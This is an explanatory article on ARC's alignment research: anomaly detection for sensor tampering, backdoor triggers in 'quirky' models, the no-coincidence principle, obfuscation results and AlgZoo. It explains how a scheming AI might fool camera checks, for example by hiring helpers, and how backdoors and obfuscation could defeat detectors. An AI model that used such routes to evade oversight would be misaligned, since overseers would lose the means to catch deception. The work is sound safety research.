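By the time Matolcsi left, ARC's proposed answer to false alarms relied on a difference between protecting the diamond and faking its picture. If the AI carries out only half of an honest plan, it may leave the door unlocked and the thief may take the diamond, but every camera will show that it is gone. If the AI carries out only half of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty stand. Overseers could therefore use a predictor to check what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions, and reject the plan if any selection of actions led to inconsistent pictures. The nanobot defence should pass, since half a swarm would either save the diamond or lose it, and the cameras would be consistent either way.

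Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and might be useful in some cases, but he describes several ways it could fail. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ possible subsets of actions, though he expects an efficient search could handle this. A more serious problem arises if the AI hires people to do the tampering or builds another AI to do it. If part of that plan is deleted, the helpers will probably do either the whole job or none of it, so the picture stays consistent.

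The method can also wrongly flag an honest AI. Suppose the thief attacks the cameras as well, and the AI defends all of them. Deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended. The thief corrupts only those, so their pictures disagree with the rest. ARC acknowledges this weakness and, according to Matolcsi, has no solution.

ARC might handle the hired helpers by deleting parts of the explanation instead of physical actions. One part would state that the helpers will alter the first camera and another that they will alter the second, so deleting either would reveal the inconsistency. But an honest plan also relies on facts such as gravity staying constant, and Matolcsi does not know what a predictor would show if that fact were deleted. He knows of no concrete method for deleting parts this way, and he suspects that ARC added the idea after its original proposal had trouble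 with new situations. He does support cruder experiments that disturb a model's inputs or activations to look for signs of deception, which would not require ARC's explanations.

### Different reasons that no test can separate

Everything so far assumes that some efficient procedure can tell any two different mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* questions this with an example from number theory. The Fermat test for whether a number n is prime takes a smaller number a, raises it to the power n, and checks that dividing the result by n leaves remainder a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

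Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test for different reasons, but someone who knew only the test could not tell which reason applied. If they asked an AI for a number that passes and has some property rare among primes, they might well get a Carmichael number. Similarly, a model might predict smiling faces on camera without containing anything that distinguishes happy people from altered cameras. If so, even a perfectly honest system could not report the difference.

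Mathematicians have since found efficient tests that separate the two kinds of number, so this is not a true counterexample, and ARC knew of none. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before they had a better one, and ARC saw no automatic way to get from it to a better one. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the claim is false, researchers who try to read a network's reasoning directly would also find no efficient way to recognise tampering. One fallback is to build so many well-protected sensors that deceiving them is harder than doing the job.

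### The easier problem of matching a trusted model

ARC often studies a version of the problem in which "anomaly" has a clear meaning. Developers have a trusted model that answers correctly but very slowly. They train a fast model to give the same answers, but worry that it is scheming and will answer differently once deployed. An anomaly is any case in which the two models would disagree. The detector has to find such cases in about the time the fast model takes, so it can't run the slow one. ARC calls this problem safe distillation, and Matolcsi understood that ARC expects to have to solve it before the general problem.

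It might be possible, because the fast model has learned to solve the same problems and its internals may contain the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. The detector would have to find that answer. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC hoped to match parts of the fast model's computation to parts of the slow model's.

Matolcsi uses chess to argue against this. The trusted model could be minimax, which finds the best move by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, and the fast model could be a strong chess-playing network. They often choose the same move. But minimax contains nothing like the network's learned sense of a good position, so he cannot imagine which parts would correspond, or how matching them would reveal that the network had chosen a bad move on purpose. He expects the same trouble if the trusted model reasons at length in words and the fast one answers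 at once. If the trusted model can also search the web, the explanation would have to include empirical regularities, facts whose cause lies in the world rather than in either network. The example suggests that a clear definition of an anomaly may not make anomalies much easier to find, though it does not prove that such a detector is impossible.

### EleutherAI's experiments with quirky models

ARC's 2022 proposal also invited experiments, for instance on models with a hidden trigger. The research group EleutherAI took up the idea with "quirky" language models, which answer a question differently depending on the name in the prompt. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt named someone like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named someone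 like "Bob". The anomaly detectors learned what was normal from easy Alice questions, then had to separate Alice cases from Bob cases on hard questions, with names that had not appeared in the easy set.

The researchers tried many ways of describing what happened inside a model. The simplest used the model's activations. Others estimated how much each part of the network affected the choice between "yes" and "no", or broke the activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers combined these descriptions with several scoring rules. One, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case lies from the average trusted case, allowing for how much trusted cases vary in each direction. Another, the local outlier factor, measures how isolated a case is compared with its nearest neighbours.

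Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores are for detectors that learned only from trusted cases, as an overseer trying to catch a model's first betrayal would have to.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
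| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

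Detection worked well on arithmetic and unevenly elsewhere, and no detector was effective across all models and tasks. The "best" columns overstate how useful the method would be in practice, because an overseer with no known anomalies could not tell which detector to choose. Some of the low scores have causes other than weak detectors. Llama did not learn the two ways of answering on three of the tasks (science questions, hemispheres and sentence implication), so there was little to detect. In the science set, nearly all the easy statements were true and nearly all the hard ones false, an extreme shift the researchers had not intended. But detection was also poor on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn both ways of answering.

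Encouragingly for ARC's idea, detectors did about as well on average when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would differ, so they were not simply noticing wrong answers. But they may have been noticing the kind of name in the prompt. When Johnston and colleagues replaced a single Alice and a single Bob with many names, detection became harder on most tasks. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reported that detection depended largely on how far apart the average Alice and Bob activations were, and called its results discouraging.

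These detectors only partly test ARC's proposal, because they use statistics of activations and never build an explanation of why the model does well. A full test isn't possible until someone can produce such explanations. Neyman gives two reasons to expect more from explanations. Simple outlier detection treats every direction in the activations as equally important, though some affect the model's behaviour far more than others, and it may miss an anomaly that shows up only in a complicated combination of activations. The methods that estimated each part's effect on the answer partly address the first concern, but EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* found that none of them consistently beat baselines that used only activations.

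### Where the work stands in 2026

In 2022, ARC spent about a third of its research effort on how to detect anomalies once it had explanations. Winer, writing on ARC's website, now lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but says that nobody has stated this hope as a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they first try to understand why models perform well.

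## Can trained networks be explained at an affordable cost?

Estimating the risk of rare catastrophes and flagging anomalies both require an explanation of the trained network. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding one for a neural network is feasible. He thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds.

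### Whether every surprise has a reason

The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many twin primes. If they ran out, most mathematicians would assume that something was preventing further pairs. This assumption is called the no-coincidence principle, a name that comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman illustrates it with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time, but people believe it because they see no reason for anything else. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, they would expect someone to be able to explain why.

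The reason does not have to be a proof. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic understanding of why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which are unproved.

Christiano extends the principle to computation in general. Suppose someone expects a search program to solve 1% of a set of random puzzles and it solves 99%. He says people have eventually found an analysis that roughly agrees with the result in essentially every such case. Neural networks are the exception so far. Nobody can derive from the weights of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how often it solves a simple class of mathematics problems, although anyone can measure that rate. Christiano believes such a network differs from other computational systems only in being far more complex.

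Matolcsi finds the principle plausible at best, and the most awkward case he raises against it is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Nearly all mathematicians expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues at ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC must therefore believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi thinks it is uncomfortable for an alignment plan to depend on this. The conjecture is not a counterexample, because someone may still find the explanation, but for the same reason no unexplained fact could refute the informal principle.

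### A version that could turn out false

Neyman's formal version gives critics a specific claim to challenge. It concerns reversible circuits, which map each string of bits to a string of the same length, with no two inputs producing the same output. A circuit on strings of 3n bits is called special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand to do so. The chance that none did would be roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still have no such input, and in the simplest cases the reason is obvious. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

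ARC conjectures that there is a fast program for checking circuits that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, which acts as the heuristic argument. For every special circuit, some advice would make the checker accept, while for 99% of random circuits, no advice would. The checker is allowed to accept some circuits that are not special. If it had to reject all such circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC considers its own conjecture much weaker.

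ARC had to discard simpler versions. One asked about circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could pass that test by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. The principle also has to allow for chance. Ten bits can pick out any of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by accident. Hilton says these need not have a reason, and the principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than this calculation predicts.

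The post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. This makes the conjecture easier to challenge, because refuting the stronger version would show that either the conjecture or the assumption is false. Neyman writes that if the conjecture failed, ARC might lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction. But proving that the checker exists would not provide a way to find the advice.

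### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC's matching sampling principle has the same gap, because it states only that a good enough explanation exists. *Competing with sampling* therefore adds a "train and explain" version that limits the time allowed for finding one. A training algorithm produces a network from a random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. An explaining algorithm receives the same seed, so it can follow every step of training and build its explanation along the way. It must finish in time proportional to the training time, and its estimates must match sampling on average over seeds.

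If explaining a network costs as much as training it, developers pay twice as much in total, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe. The formal statement allows the cost of explaining to be any fixed multiple of the cost of training, so it could be true even if explanations were too expensive to use.

Following the training also reveals facts that nobody could recover later. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The weights contain no structure that explains the high average. An algorithm that followed the selection can record what happened, and the estimator has to take that record as given.

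Christiano argues from the history of mathematics that explaining trained networks may be practical. People have discovered and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complicated behaviour, so he hopes it could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. The comparison is suggestive, but mathematicians choose problems that look tractable, and a developer who needs to explain a particular network can't choose an easier one.

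Matolcsi also points to a practical difficulty with building an explanation as a model trains. Most of a language model's training is spent predicting the next token in a huge body of text. An explanation built up during that stage would have to account for the model's general success at prediction, and later training would have to be able to turn it into an explanation of any particular behaviour. If a company was still building on a model it had trained years earlier, ARC would have missed the stage it needed to observe. Matolcsi thought ARC accepted that this could be fatal to its approach, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

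### Why inspecting the finished network may fail

ARC wants to watch training because a finished network could be too scrambled to analyse. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Winer explains on ARC's website that analysing a finished network would be hopeless in the worst case if its weights were scrambled this way. He thinks the structure might still be visible when training adds it.

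Whenever the model learned something, the explanation would include it too. Suppose the model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows this. An explanation that included this fact could raise the estimated probability of catastrophe when the model recommended the chemical. Winer accepts that, very loosely, this amounts to training a second model that is honest by construction.

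Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied the problem of a finished program in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They describe a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen input, called the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. A defender sees the function and an input, and must detect whether the input is a trigger. They prove three main results:

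- A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed almost every time if the attacker may alter only a small enough fraction of inputs. The fraction must be much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible functions are.
- If an efficient algorithm can learn the possible functions from examples, an efficient defence exists. The defender learns a copy from random inputs, which almost never include the trigger, and checks whether the copy disagrees with the original on the suspicious input.
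- Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker can start with a function whose outputs look random, change one of them, and obfuscate the program so that the change is undetectable.

In ARC's *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) gives deceptive alignment as a motive for the research, because a sign that training is over would work like a backdoor trigger. Hilton also warns that the lessons are only as good as the analogy. The impossibility result assumes an attacker who obfuscates on purpose, and nobody has shown that gradient descent does anything similar. The defender in the game also never sees how the function was produced. The result therefore gives ARC a reason to watch training, but it doesn't show that watching would be enough.

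There is little evidence yet that trained networks can be explained with a practical amount of computation. ARC's most direct attempt uses a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which gradient descent adjusts only the last set of weights. Low-order cumulants are not enough to describe such a network, but ARC believes an explaining algorithm could collect the missing information during training. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on using that information but had no complete solution. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator.

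### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi expects the programme to fail mainly because of empirical regularities, which are facts that a model learns from data but whose causes lie outside the model. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves the 2008 US election and everything that led to it. None of that history is in the weights, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to accept the pairing as a brute fact.

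If an explanation can include brute facts, one of them might be "the model behaves nicely when a prompt asks it to". Accepting that regularity would not help overseers learn whether the model is waiting for a chance to seize power. ARC therefore needs a search that accepts the "Obama" regularity as a brute fact but looks for an explanation of the good behaviour.

ARC hopes to draw this line automatically, by defining a score for explanations and giving the search a computing budget, set as a percentage of the compute used in training. The search would explain whatever improved the score most easily, and would ideally reach every part of the model that could hide deception before the budget ran out. If the model was scheming, the search would have to find that its good behaviour follows from two simpler facts: it seeks power, and appearing nice in tests helps it get power. Matolcsi knows of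 no good plan for a scoring rule that would do this, and doubts that one is possible.

One of his examples shows how a sensible rule could go wrong. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned any connection between them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. A search rewarded for such improvements might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never used. Because there is always more of the world to explain, the search could take far more compute than training and still never reach the scheming.

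Matolcsi worries that the obvious remedy, explaining only what the model itself knows, treats the model too much like a person. The idea has no clear meaning for a small network that picks out the second-largest number in a list, the kind of network ARC was studying. Explaining only the model's reasoning, and not its picture of the world, might not help either, because the two are probably hard to separate and the reasoning may have as many unexplained quirks as human psychology.

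ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector, so that it would have to explain only the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. When Matolcsi left, ARC had no method for tracing the output back to those parts.

Explaining a model's success is harder if the model uses outside tools, because the explanation must cover them too. If the model solves problems by running Python code, the explanation must include why the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation must include something about the internet or human nature. ARC concluded that the explanation needs only as much information about these things as the model has. But ARC also wants to explain why the model really succeeds, which may differ from why the model expects to succeed, and Matolcsi never understood how both requirements could be met.

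Other agents make this even harder. A shopper can predict that the shelves will have food tomorrow without knowing how the staff stock them, because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. Explanations of a world full of agents will need such shortcuts. But "the cameras will show the diamond because a competent AI wants them to" is the same kind of shortcut, and it is true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

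### Replies to Matolcsi

One reply compares the search for explanations with ordinary training. A network has too little room to memorise every fact about falling fruit separately, so it has to learn something more general, but it simply memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack". Gradient descent produces this division by reducing the model's errors, without anyone specifying which facts to memorise. A well-chosen score for explanations might reproduce the division, so that only what the model had memorised could be treated as brute fact. Deception would then need an explanation, because a model works it out from its goals.

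Matolcsi was not persuaded. He sees training as roughly a preference for simple models that fit the data, which doesn't necessarily rule out scheming. The search for explanations must also reliably uncover scheming, even when doing so neither improves nor simplifies the explanation of the model's performance, while ignoring the many other details that are equally irrelevant to performance. The analogy makes it plausible that some scoring rule could sort facts sensibly, but gives no reason to expect that rule to favour the facts overseers need.

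Hilton defended a narrower goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought this was the best case for ARC's work, because such a theory would probably be useful for something even if the specific plans for anomaly detection or rare events failed. Matolcsi answered that this goal would run into empirical regularities too. Hilton came to agree that no realistic alignment application could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The one exception he and his colleagues came up with was estimating a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which they did not find especially compelling. He still thought empirical regularities would be easier to tackle once ARC had explanations to work with, but accepted that it was worth working on both to some extent at the same time.

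Winer's 2026 account on ARC's website proposes that overseers learn about a model's inputs by sampling and study the model itself by mechanistic analysis. Sampling is necessary because nobody can deduce, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. Winer considers it safe for this purpose because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to overseers. The exception is data that someone has deliberately poisoned.

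In Winer's simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown centre. Overseers estimate the centre from samples, then use the model's structure to deduce its average output. The expected error falls at the same rate as with ordinary sampling but starts lower. Winer says this has turned real data from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach into a series of bounded technical questions, though ARC has spent very little time on them.

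The proposal handles facts about the inputs well, but it is less clear how it deals with facts the model has already learned. The model's knowledge of Obama, for example, is stored in the same weights as whatever makes it behave well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano likewise wants to separate learning about the environment from analysing the model's internals, but he lists this among the goals ARC has yet to achieve.

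### AlgZoo

ARC's experiments on trained networks use fully defined mathematical tasks instead of real data, so in principle nothing has to be left unexplained. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or adjustable numbers. They perform four kinds of task: finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, finding the median, finding the median's position, and finding the longest cycle. For ARC, explaining one of these networks means deducing its accuracy from its weights.

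The researchers studied three networks that find the second-largest number. The smallest has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 attempts. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, with a simple formula in each. The answer is always right in four of them. In the other two, the network gives the two numbers almost equal weight, with a mismatch of about 1 part in 2,048, so it fails only when they are nearly tied. Calculating the error rate from that mismatch takes a few steps, whereas measuring it would take tens of thousands of samples.

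ARC also measures, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Here the total is about 40 bits, which is plausibly no more than training needed to select these weights, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less understand the network.

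The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking it region by region is no longer practical. The researchers worked out approximately what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Several of these neurons track the largest number seen so far, leaving out one particular entry. This is useful because leaving out an entry lowers the maximum only if that entry was the largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not match them to the handmade design. They also did not know how the errors in their approximations add up. They could therefore describe part of the mechanism but could not deduce the trained network's accuracy.

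ARC has challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, and says that success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major research breakthrough. Several outsiders have described further parts of the circuit. One commenter on Christiano's post claims to have computed the accuracy exactly, but the code is private, and the AI-written summary does not compare the computation required with that of sampling. ARC's blog listed no solution as of 28 September 2026.

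Christiano wrote in August 2026 that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC's account of the two smallest networks sounds more positive, but people analysed those by hand. ARC is betting on an automatic method of explanation whose compute requirements keep pace with those of training, and work on AlgZoo has not produced one. The 432-parameter network is also hard to explain even though it learned nothing about the world, so empirical regularities are not the only obstacle.

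### The odds

Matolcsi gives ARC's ambitious agenda about a 0% chance of producing a principled, scalable solution to a significant part of alignment. He admits that the figure may sound overconfident, but says that if he raised it only for fear of overconfidence, the stakes would oblige him to work at ARC. The figure is therefore better read as a refusal to act on very small probabilities than as a precise forecast. He still sees a decent chance that the research will produce some useful empirical technique.

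Christiano says people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. His own figure in *Returning to ARC* is about 10%, but for a more exact goal with a deadline. Before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use it to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. This figure can be much lower than his odds on either bet, because explanations might exist and be practical to find even if ARC doesn't find the method in time. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, counting its smaller benefits, might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

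Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. He is willing to give up any method that scales worse than training. Winer says that continued failure to find good toy examples of turning structure into advice would be "a huge red flag". Matolcsi says he would be extremely impressed and have some hope for realistic models if one method could explain several networks that perform different algorithmic tasks.
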